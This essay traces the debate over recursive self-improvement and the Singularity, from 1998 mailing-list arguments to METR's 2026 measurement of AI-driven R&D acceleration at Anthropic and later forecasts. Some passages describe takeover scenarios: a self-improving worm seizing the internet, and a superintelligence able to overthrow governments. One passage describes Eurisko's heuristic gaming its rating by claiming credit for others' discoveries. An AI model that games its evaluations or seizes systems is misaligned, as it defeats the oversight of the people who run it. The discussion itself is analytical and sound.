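His reply was that people don't rewire their own brains. Genes set up a process that wires the brain as it grows, and this process is far less intelligent than a person and doesn't improve when the person becomes cleverer. Humans were never self-improving in this sense, so they are not an example of a self-improving mind that stalled. This is his strongest argument in the exchange, but it only removes a reason to expect a plateau at human level and gives no reason to expect runaway improvement.

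He based this partly on the claim that a "human-equivalent" AI would be more capable than a human, because it would combine human judgment with a machine's speed and accuracy. He imagined a Garry Kasparov who wonders how to get a queen to a certain square, pauses for a fraction of a second, and in that time examines a million moves. This idea has held up well, since current AI models can write a small program while solving a problem, run it and use the result.

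He also conceded, twice, that More "could be right", because nobody knew how much computing power a seed AI would need. Human programmers might be much worse at building a mind than the process that wires brains. Their crude seed AI might then need a hundred times the computing power of a brain, but it would have enormous room to improve, because once it became as efficient as a brain, it could match its earlier intelligence with only 1% of its hardware.

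If the programmers did better than the brain's own wiring process, the seed AI might reach human ability with a tenth of a brain's power. In this case it could get stuck, because it would have no spare hardware and might be no better at programming than its makers. Yudkowsky thought that such an AI could stay at human level for years, through two or three more doublings of computing power, before surpassing it. "I think ten years is the upper limit," he wrote. Two or three doublings took three to five years at the time, and he did not explain why his limit was ten.

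### Two readings of Eurisko

The nearest thing to evidence was Eurisko, a program Lenat wrote around 1980. It worked with heuristics, rules of thumb for finding promising ideas, and represented them in the same way as everything else it dealt with, so it could use heuristics to invent and improve heuristics. In 1981 it helped Lenat win a national tournament of Traveller, a game of space warfare, with a very unorthodox fleet. Lenat had thrown out a lot of its bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit. He also found that one heuristic had earned a very high rating by listing itself as the inventor of other heuristics' discoveries.

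Eurisko did not take off. Yudkowsky thought this was because it could improve its rules but could not program a new domain, meaning a new subject to work on. He took this as a precedent for where a seed AI would get stuck. Until it understood program architecture, an AI could only "optimize optimizers". Then it could write new abilities or design a better AI outright. He suspected that understanding program architecture was the last bottleneck before superintelligence, but added that "it's just a guess".

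Hanson pointed out that Lenat had drawn a different lesson. Lenat believed that researchers had already found most of the big insights and that progress now depended on collecting huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge, which was why he had moved on to Cyc. Yudkowsky answered on 10 September 1998 that "Lenat's wrong" and that Cyc had failed all its major goals. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but its failure showed only that typing in small pieces of knowledge didn't work, not that a few big insights would.

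Hanson had proposed a test of the big-insight theory. If half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Yudkowsky wrote out five, one sentence each. The sentence for neural networks began "Catch a pattern in a lot of small, trainable elements". He compared such insights to general relativity, which can be stated in two sentences but takes years to understand.

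That sentence about neural networks describes the idea that eventually worked, but someone who read it in 1998 would still have been far from building a modern language model. That took another two decades of mostly small improvements in design, training methods and chips, which is closer to Hanson's view of how progress happens.

### Sharp snaps or faster growth

Two days earlier, Hanson had asked why an isolated seed AI should find "a very long stream of easy big win improvements" in its own design, which he called the big question. He argued that experience with people and economies suggested otherwise. People try the easy big wins first, so later improvements are harder. The world economy improves as a whole, and no single creature improves itself alone. Big wins are also very rare, so most growth comes from accumulating small ones.

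Yudkowsky replied that nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences, so no analogy could help. His case was basically "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He expected "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain in intelligence would either be enough to sustain further improvement or not, making progress either very easy or very hard for the AI. Although he had just dismissed analogies, he also thought history supported him, citing evolution's long periods of stability followed by sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe.

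Hanson accepted that breakthroughs had happened, but he thought they had changed the rate of growth without producing a sudden jump in level. For example, the number of Cro-Magnons had not multiplied by a hundred in a few years. He concluded that history gave some reason to expect faster growth in the future, but very little to expect "AI gods in a few weeks".

Yudkowsky tried to express the difference in an equation, y′ = P(y). Here y is the level of progress and y′ is how fast it is rising, so the speed depends on the level already reached. Under biological evolution, the speed depends instead on something outside the creature. He said he would bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would not follow the equation. He meant it only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies.

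The equation is compatible with Hanson's view too, because the rate of progress depends on P. If P(y) = y, progress is exponential. If P(y) = y², it becomes infinite in a finite time. If P(y) = 1/y, each step is slower than the last. Yudkowsky had shown that a self-improving AI is a feedback loop, which Hanson never denied, so the disagreement was again about the size of r.

John Clark, another list member, asked what would happen if progress did need a billion small insights but the rate of discovering them rose astronomically. This was the most promising suggestion in the thread, because it allowed runaway improvement without any big wins. Hanson replied that he would first need to hear why the rate should rise like that. He also wanted to return to Vinge's version of the Singularity, and decided that he had better stop responding to Yudkowsky.

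### Sandberg asks why it would be sudden

Leitl expected a sudden jump for different reasons. He thought that programmers wasted most of what their hardware could do, that the waste was growing, and that some evolved program would eventually learn to use the spare capacity. In the spring of 2001 Anders Sandberg agreed about the waste but told Leitl he was assuming, without defending it, that software would improve in one leap and not gradually.

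Leitl replied on 1 May, "Of course I made a hidden assumption," and named two things that could make the change abrupt. One was feedback in the mutation function, which he had long wanted to evolve. Early versions would choose changes badly and have to search by brute force. But once somebody had used enough computing time to evolve the function, it would "suddenly start becoming much better".

The other was a hostile takeover of the internet. Leitl pictured somebody putting such a function into a simple worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer. The worm would find most of the network's security holes and bring the network down, along with much of the world's economy, until people had patched it. He thought this would be a good outcome if it happened early, because the network would be much tougher afterwards. He was more worried about somebody using the same method to make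 a brain, and strongly advised against trying it.

Sandberg was not optimistic about the feedback because he suspected that a mutation function suited to one problem would not suit another. A takeover of the network would depend on how well people had secured it by then, which was hard to predict. Leitl jokingly admitted in reply that his arguments were half-baked and that Sandberg had spotted this instantly.

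Leitl's first mechanism needs each improvement to make the next one easier, so Hanson's objection applies to it in full. The second doesn't depend on this, because a program that seized a million computers would gain a great deal of power at once, even if it never learned to improve itself. But this would be a single step, and the program would need some other way to keep gaining power when it ran out of computers to seize.

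### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. By then each had a much more developed theory. MIRI later collected the posts in a book.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, each fission led to about 1.0006 further fissions on average. The reaction doubled every couple of minutes, but at 0.9994 it would have died away. He thought that an AI project might work for years with few results and then pass a similar threshold, after which one machine could outpace the rest of the world.

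The analogy explains well why a small difference in r matters so much. But a physicist can calculate the number for a pile of uranium and graphite, and it stays nearly constant as the reaction grows, whereas the dispute about AI was largely over whether improvements get harder to find.

Hanson saw three main periods in the history of economic growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each with far faster growth than the one before. If the pattern continued, the next period might have a world economy that doubled in weeks. He thought the most likely cause would be copies of human brains running on computers. But he rejected the idea that one project could bring about such growth alone. Companies buy from each other, copy each other and hire each other's staff, so he expected many of them to advance together.

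They also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky stressed architecture, meaning a few deep insights about how to think, while Hanson stressed content, meaning the enormous store of knowledge and minor skills that any useful mind needs. Hanson's view has held up better. Several companies now build leading models on broadly similar designs and spend vast sums on training data and computers, and none has pulled far ahead of the others so far.

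### METR's measurement

The dispute went on for years with little data. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a best estimate of 1.9 for the speed-up on this index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did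 not explain the speed-up, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

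Anthropic could also redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. Public data supports the finding that progress sped up, but the 80% figure is much harder for an outsider to judge because most of the reasons for it are missing.

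Hanson's distinction between a jump in level and a change in the growth rate matters here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the publicly released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress at the old rate before and after it. That explanation no longer works when Anthropic's internal models are included, and the rate itself has risen. Hanson thought history supported this kind of change. It is also partly the feedback Yudkowsky predicted, since AI is the most likely cause.

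### From a faster pace to r

A doubled pace does not show whether r is above 1. A very good tool may permanently double a company's pace without leading to any further acceleration. To estimate r, we would need to know whether the models Anthropic builds at this faster pace will speed up its research by as much again.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, tried to calculate how much help the researchers must be getting. The reasoning in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

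1. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If compute has not sped up, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast to double the total. For example, if algorithms used to supply 60% of progress, they would now have to improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3.
2. Researchers need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and only labour gets a boost, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. That gives a figure between 4 and 9.
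3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it may need to be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about 12, which is surprisingly close. Cotra says that a boost of 10 is like putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. She concluded from this that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

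But the same calculation incorporates much of what More and Hanson said in 1998. If it is right, researchers working ten times as fast have made progress only twice as fast. Much of the remaining speedup has been lost to waiting for experiments, as More expected, and to ideas becoming harder to find, as Hanson expected. These losses have not stopped the acceleration, but they show how an AI could become an extremely good researcher and still have an r below 1.

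Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, drew a more cautious conclusion in Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*. He distinguished two claims that people tend to conflate: that AI will soon do all of AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The second claim depends on a loop with three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In the earlier illustration, r is roughly the product of the strengths of these links.

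Davidson thought the report showed that the first link was much stronger than he had believed, and the third looked a bit stronger. He changed his mind least about the second, because researchers may run short of computers for their experiments. Anthropic's results count against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps unless computing grows faster too, but they do not test the milder view that computing will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case even very clever researchers could not find them on existing computers. He concluded that the evidence favours acceleration but that "It could still go either way."

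In economic models of self-improving software, the outcome often depends on the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the supply of computers is fixed, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research. If the returns are 0.5, each doubling in quality takes twice as long as the one before. If they are 1, every doubling takes the same time. If they are 2, each takes about 71% as long as the one before, and in the model software quality becomes infinite in a finite time.

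The need for experiments greatly raises the returns required for an explosion. If labour and computing matter equally, as in Cotra's second step, and computing stays fixed, returns of 2 produce only a steady pace, and an explosion needs returns above 2. So two people can agree on how fast ideas are getting harder to find and still disagree about whether there will be an explosion, because they disagree about how much experiments matter. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either quantity for the leading AI companies.

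### A company is not a seed AI

METR measured a large company, whereas Yudkowsky had described a single program that rewrites itself. Anthropic's models help people build the next model by writing code and assisting with research, but the next model then needs its own training run on a great many chips. The existing models do not edit their own learned numbers to make themselves smarter.

People are still essential to this loop. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

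In 1998 Yudkowsky used letters to explain what set a seed AI apart. Evolution improving humans was "A" optimised by "B", whereas a seed AI would be "C" optimised by "C", and he expected the two to behave very differently. Anthropic's situation is between the two. People and one model improve the next model, which takes over a larger share of the work. If AI eventually does all of the work, the process will be much closer to "C" optimised by "C", although it will still rely on many experiments run in data centres rather than on one program rewriting its own source code.

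As More predicted, human-level performance has not led immediately to superintelligence. Machines have overtaken people at one task after another, over years, and no single day stands out as the day AI reached human level. Yudkowsky had expected a sudden jump that would start below human intelligence and quickly pass it, and nothing like that has happened. His claim that a plateau would last at most ten years remains untested, because there has been no plateau.

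METR's next measurement, if Anthropic allows one, will be the most useful evidence about r. If r is below 1, the speed-up should level off even though the models keep getting better. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the coming twelve months, but it was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

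## Was the Singularity inevitable, and could anyone date it?

The pace of the outside world would limit even a program that kept improving itself. Some contributors to Hanson's 1998 discussion expected this to slow any Singularity so much that it would not deserve the name. Yudkowsky thought nothing could stop it. He wrote, "It happens to everyone and it will happen to us," where "everyone" meant every intelligent species that doesn't destroy itself first.

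Yudkowsky had called the Singularity good and inevitable. In his published answers to the commenters, Vinge admitted that he badly wanted to agree, and distrusted the claim for that reason. He remarked that many of the most persuasive ideologies include this pair of claims, whether or not they are true. He preferred to treat the Singularity as one of the likelier scenarios. Another was that humanity would destroy itself with weapons that more and more groups could obtain.

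### Resistance from the rest of the world

Gregory Benford's remark that a "resistive term" removes any singularity is mathematically correct. In an example with invented numbers, technology stands at level y = 1 today and y rises at a rate of y²/10 a year, so it becomes infinite after ten years. Subtracting a resistance of y³/1000 from that rate lowers it by only 1% at first, but the resistance grows faster than the y²/10 term, so y can never pass 100.

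The same example shows why this did not worry Vinge, who had never claimed that anything would become infinite. Even with the resistance, y reaches 99 in just under eleven years. A ninety-nine-fold change in that time would still alarm the people living through it, even though it is finite.

Benford also thought that most of humanity would take no part. A small group might advance out of everyone else's view, but it would have to protect itself from outraged and envious neighbours, and it would need the rest of humanity if it wanted physical power. Vinge objected only to the last point, because he thought such beings would soon have their own infrastructure.

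Max More developed the argument from friction most fully. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their speed. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before the benefits began to show up in productivity, because companies first had to reorganise. He suspected that computer scientists found it easier than economists did to imagine the world transformed overnight. He allowed that a superintelligence could change the physical world much faster if advanced robots and nanotechnology already existed when it arrived.

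Anders Sandberg asked how small a group could keep technology advancing indefinitely without outside help. New projects need specialists from more and more fields, so a small group can't easily get far ahead in everything. He guessed the answer was between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

Vinge still thought the transition would be extremely fast. He expected new technologies to be so much better, and so easy to install, that people would adopt them even where they had invested heavily in older ones. Yudkowsky accepted that economies can adapt only so fast, and worried that a seed AI by 2010 would put them under enormous stress. He therefore wanted developers to speed up stabilising uses of AI, such as education, and hold back any that would raise productivity fast enough to cause mass unemployment.

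More's argument has held up so far, although AI has not yet become the superintelligence he was discussing. The argument applies best to the economy as a whole. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it is ready, without waiting for anyone else to reorganise, so such friction may do little to slow the self-improvement loop.

### Vinge's essay from 2050

Vinge also asked readers to pretend that it was 2050, that no Singularity had happened, and that they had to explain why this had been obvious all along. His own explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of computing power would then add the same fixed amount, so making a computer a million times faster would add only about twenty times as much as a single doubling. In this scenario, every attempt to build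 something larger and more complex would end in disaster, and the analysts of 2050 would see these disasters as proof of a law.

He didn't claim that the law was true, and admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness", but he used it to decide which signs to watch for. If programmers went on building deterministic systems by ordinary software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems became unpredictable and people began to describe them in biological terms, a Singularity was likely. He thought this might happen in ten or fifteen years. He answered the objection that nobody would trust an unpredictable system with human lives by saying that people had long trusted animals with them, and gave Lassie as an example.

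This test was unusually good because it named something observable well before the event. The result favoured a Singularity, but came about a decade late. The leading AI systems are now trained networks whose behaviour their makers often discover only by experiment, and researchers commonly speak of growing them. Vinge's second suggested sign was lasting unemployment caused by technology, not just jobs moving between industries. The evidence for that is still mixed.

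### The lower half of an S-curve

Other doubts concerned extrapolating growth trends. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commenters, recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Chislenko noted that people had projected growth in population and then in energy use, and that both had slowed. Expansion into space came next, but people turned their attention to computers before it had time to slow. He suspected that people always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak. Vinge accepted this as a general rule but thought computing power deserved special attention because it might plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, which the other trends could not.

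Sandberg listed several meanings of "Singularity", including one in which progress as a whole slows down. He called this the "inflexion point", where an S-curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten out. On this reading, the Singularity is the moment of fastest change, and life becomes calmer afterwards.

The lower part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. For example, one quantity might start at 1 and double every year, while another starts the same way but follows a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, towards a ceiling of 1,000. After five years the first is at 32 and the second at 31, a gap too small to see in any real data. After ten years they are at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970. By the time anyone can tell them apart, the second is already near its steepest point.

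### Modis counts milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist who had become a business forecaster, tried to find out where on the curve we are. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected 302 dates from thirteen lists of great turning points since the big bang, one of them by the astronomer Carl Sagan. The dates fell into clusters, and he used these to derive 28 standard milestones.

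Modis assumed that all the milestones were about equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. A milestone followed by a 100-year gap therefore added ten times as much complexity as one followed by a 1,000-year gap. He then plotted the added complexity against each milestone's number in the sequence, not its date, and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve. The logistic curve fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70%, against 30% for the exponential.

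The two curves fit the past almost equally well but lead to very different futures. On the logistic curve, change had been fastest around 1990. Modis dated the arrival of the internet to 1995, and the next milestones after it would come in 2033 and 2078 on the logistic curve, but in 2008, 2015 and 2018 on the exponential one. Each gap on the exponential curve is a little less than half the one before. Such gaps never add up to more than about 25 years, however many there are, so an endless series of milestones would have arrived by the end of 2020, which would have been a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

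A serious weakness of the method is that whether the curve is bending depends on the most recent milestones, and almost all the lists neglected the twentieth century. Modis drew up the thirteenth list himself, partly to fill this gap, so his evidence for a slowdown rests heavily on which recent events he thought important. Lanier had already asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether such trends predict anything or just connect arbitrarily chosen points.

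Kurzweil used Modis's lists in the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* as evidence of acceleration. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) wrote that some of the lists were weak, including one that a biology professor had posted for a class assignment, and that two were not independent of the rest. Kurzweil had also counted the average of thirteen of the lists as another list, and then claimed fifteen independent sources. Modis conceded that his own fits were too uncertain to take seriously and that he had stopped reading Kurzweil's book around page 150.

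His best criticism was of the "knee", the point at which Kurzweil thought an exponential curve becomes explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, because it grows by the same percentage in each equal period, and where it seems to shoot upwards depends on the scale of the graph.

Modis then made a more doubtful argument. He looked at three S-curves, for world population, American oil production and transistors on a chip, and marked where an observer might have seen a knee. The knees fell between 3% and 28% of the final ceiling. He concluded that anything at its knee has less than a hundredfold growth left. By that rule, if Kurzweil's knee came in 2045, computing power would grow less than a hundredfold afterward, whereas Kurzweil expected it to grow more than a hundred trillion trillion times.

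Three examples, with knees located by eye, can't support a general law. One of them, American oil production, seemed to be in permanent decline when Modis wrote, but fracking opened up new deposits and production rose to record levels. Kurzweil expected new technologies to sustain progress in computing in the same way.

According to Modis, Kurzweil accepted that growth has limits and that his exponentials would eventually turn into S-curves, but only a very long time from now. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also credited Kurzweil with acknowledging limits, though he thought him far too optimistic. Kurzweil also objected to Modis's method, arguing that a shorter gap between milestones does not always mean more complexity, because a mass extinction is a milestone that reduces it. Modis replied that by the next milestone the world was always more complex than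 before.

Two decades later, in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that no milestones had appeared in 2008, 2015 or 2018, and he still expected the next one in 2033. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, at least eight years earlier than he had forecast. He now expected the next one around 2050. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) still thought that change might soon begin to slow. He was right that the exponential forecast would fail, but his own is hard to test because he decides what counts as a milestone.

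### 2020, 2520 or tomorrow

In October 2000 Andrew Lias, a member of the Extropians list, argued that nobody could date the Singularity. AI researchers had embarrassed themselves so often with overconfident forecasts that outsiders treated the subject as a joke. Lias agreed that an explosion of intelligence was becoming possible, but thought it foolish to claim it would happen before any given year. It might happen by 2020, in 2520, or tomorrow if some obscure line of research unexpectedly succeeded.

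Leitl thought this too harsh. "We can surely assign probabilities," he wrote, provided that no war, asteroid or "terminal boredom" intervened. He thought a Singularity the next day was extremely unlikely, but his probability rose quickly after that, peaked slightly after 2020 and dropped off long before 2520. He would be "genuinely surprised" if nothing had happened by 2050. If he was wrong, he invited people to call him at his old people's home or leave a note by the dewar, the flask in which cryonics companies store bodies.

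Leitl had the stronger argument. Lias was right that nobody knew what would speed up or delay the Singularity, but someone who doesn't know a date can still think one century more likely than another. Lias's own fears depended on such a judgment. He worried that the Singularity might come in his lifetime and leave him behind or kill him, and said he would probably lobby to prevent or safely delay it if he knew of a way. Leitl answered that people could at most delay it.

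But Leitl did not explain where his peak came from, and he attached no numbers to it. The same was true of most dates in circulation:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine cleverer than any person, more likely than not before 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023; surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | No superhuman intelligence by 2023; 2030 still open |
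| Vinge, 1996 | Computers probably reach superhuman power within thirty years | True of some tasks, but not in general |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | Singularity between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Target of a seed AI by 2010, preferably 2005 | Nobody built one |
| Leitl, 2000 | Most likely slightly after 2020; surprised if not before 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI in 2029, Singularity in 2045 | Open |

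Yudkowsky's target dates look worst, although they were deadlines, not forecasts. He wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, but that the deadline increasingly looked more like 2005, and he had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005". The deadlines depended on a forecast of when nanotechnological weapons would arrive, and those weapons still don't exist. He was also much more willing than Leitl to believe that a Singularity could happen tomorrow. He said he would have put the chance of one at 5% when Lenat first ran Eurisko.

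Most of the surviving forecasts cover long periods, which makes them hard to refute. Kurzweil was more willing to name a year, and he has also graded his own predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that, of 108 predictions he published in 1999, he rated 89 entirely correct by the end of 2009 and just one plainly wrong. The magazine found scoring them "a difficult and contentious exercise", since much depends on how generously one reads the wording.

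Kurzweil's hardware forecasts are easier to check. *Halfway to the Singularity* compares one of them with his own later data. He predicted that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ operations a second by 2023, but it bought roughly a hundredth of that. AI has advanced anyway, largely because companies spent billions of dollars on computers instead of waiting for prices to fall. A forecaster who looked only at the price of computing would have missed this.

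### Could anyone see past it?

Vinge had also claimed that people could not know what lay beyond the Singularity, and that we would understand superhuman minds about as well as goldfish understand us. Bostrom, however, expected the values of a superintelligence to make its world fairly predictable. He thought there might be only a few plausible sets of values, and that each would lead to a particular end state. He admitted that it might be very hard to work out the details of that state, or how it would feel to live in it.

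Damien Sullivan attacked the comparison with goldfish. A person with enough paper can carry out any calculation a computer can, so Sullivan thought the difference between us and a superhuman mind would resemble the difference between an old computer and a new one with more memory, not between a computer and a wristwatch. Some ideas might be too big for us to hold in our heads, but he did not believe a superhuman mind could do anything a broad-minded person couldn't understand, given time and data.

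Yudkowsky called this "flat wrong", but added that it was much better than being too vague to be wrong. He asked Sullivan to imagine a process that no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) internal states could reproduce. With unlimited time and paper, a person could work through the process step by step, but a brain, with about 10¹⁴ connections, would never have room to represent what the process was doing as a whole. In the same way, someone could train a dog to push the symbols around without it understanding anything.

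Yudkowsky's example depends on there being no smaller machine that could do the job. A counter that runs from one to a quintillion passes through as many states, but a child can understand it because a simple rule generates them all. Yudkowsky's example has no such rule, so it proves that there are processes nobody can understand, but not that a superintelligence would be one of them in the ways people care about.

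He called his second argument the simplicity barrier. When people imagine the future, they change a few things and leave the rest as it is. But most of human life rests on evolution, everyday physics and competition between individuals, and he expected that superintelligence would end its dependence on all three. Anyone who predicts that people will still have jobs or rivals is therefore assuming conditions that may no longer exist. This is a good reason for forecasters to check their assumptions, but it doesn't mean they should give up forecasting.

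Yudkowsky also made a large concession that came close to Bostrom's position. He said he might even bet that the behaviour of superhuman beings, as seen by us, would follow a few simple rules, because the basic questions about our fate, such as whether they would need our atoms or value us, seemed to have yes-or-no answers.

Vinge also retreated, standing by only the milder claim that progress would become harder to understand. He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, who thought that a mind capable of abstract thought could grasp the general nature of a cleverer one. Vinge found it increasingly plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be not much deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath.

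That milder claim fits today's AI well. Nobody can follow all the calculations inside a large language model, but people can measure what it does and check a proof it has found, even if they could never have found the proof themselves.

### The forecasts of November 2026

People who follow AI closely still disagree about dates, and some have recently changed their estimates substantially. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, said on the Limitless Podcast in 2025 that there was a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

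Progress in mathematics did the most to change Patel's mind. He writes that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without being able to do either. He also thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know which changes make a model better. Trying thousands of small ideas might be an excellent way to find those changes, even though it would be a poor way to deepen mathematics.

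In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied to a reader who asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI all day, because the reader did and saw nothing of the kind. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and complained that a system able to solve a Millennium Prize problem can't edit his videos. He expects AI to become very good at AI research first, and then to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

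Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work of measuring capability is choosing what to measure, since a model can score well on a bad test without becoming more capable. Patel replied that good tests exist, such as measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. This answers only part of her objection, because a model trained to do well on that test might still learn little else.

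In a debate Patel hosted on 27 November, two researchers estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts it at about 20%, or 10–20% in his own words. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that better software alone, running on a fixed supply of computers, can sustain the feedback behind such an explosion for long enough. His median date for full automation is 2040.

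Others are closer to Kokotajlo. If nobody slows down, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, according to Dwarkesh Patel's summary of his views, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

More's argument about friction has also survived. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an earlier podcast, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, which required changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as extra horsepower. They expected very clever AI to be one part of a similar process. Patel's forecast is compatible with much of this, since AI could equal every human expert well before the economy had adjusted to it.

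Erdil made some predictions that people can check much sooner. By next year he expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not. It will be harder to judge whose forecast of an explosion was better. If Kokotajlo gives a 60% chance of one before 2029 and Erdil gives 20%, their chances of no explosion by then are 40% and 80%. Erdil's is only twice as high, and both could reasonably say that they had allowed for that outcome.

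## Why did engineers ask for running code?

Engineers asked to see the program because that was a quick way to judge a plan to bring about the Singularity, whereas an argument about when it would come could be settled only by waiting. They made this request most bluntly to the Singularity Institute in April 2001, when *Wired* covered its work on Friendly AI and the Extropians list argued about the article for a week.

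Yudkowsky had released a first version of his Friendly AI document on 18 April, after eight months of writing. It was about as long as a novel. The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), followed in June. It describes the design features that he thought would make an AI benevolent, and how an AI's psychology would probably differ from ours.

*Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) appeared in *Wired* the morning after the first release. Declan McCullagh noted that Yudkowsky, then 21, had done endless theorizing but little programming. McCullagh had also asked AI researchers what they thought. One, whom he described as well known but did not name, answered: "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code."

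Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of a leading AI journal, was more polite. He thought making a system reasonably intelligent would be so hard that the problem of making it friendly would then be "relatively easy to solve". His objection is more interesting than the anonymous one because it is a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

Yudkowsky had left himself open to criticism by telling McCullagh that the institute had no code yet but did have something "pretty near the code level", which any fairly advanced AI project could readily implement. When Leitl forwarded the article to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky complained that he had finally convinced the transhumanists he was for real and would now have to start again with everyone else. Leitl replied that Yudkowsky was certainly a real person, but "That your project is also for real, no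 way." He sided with the anonymous researcher and added, "Nothing convinces better than a killer demo."

### The volunteer who waited

Adrian Tymes, a programmer on the list, agreed with Leitl and also complained that he was still waiting to help build Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky wanted for the AI. When Tymes had offered to help, many months earlier and possibly more than a year, Yudkowsky had asked him to wait while he put his notes in order. Tymes could not tell whether Yudkowsky was disorganised or the notes did not exist, and thought either was a bad sign.

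Tymes then gave the best explanation in the thread of why engineers care so much about code. He had learned from building complex systems that a design you keep in your head always seems more complete than it is, and that you find the gaps when you write it out in enough detail for somebody else to build. He had once posted a calculator for a plasma engine to the list, and only then noticed that his equations were wrong. Writing it out had helped him even though, as far as he knew, no reader ever spotted the error.

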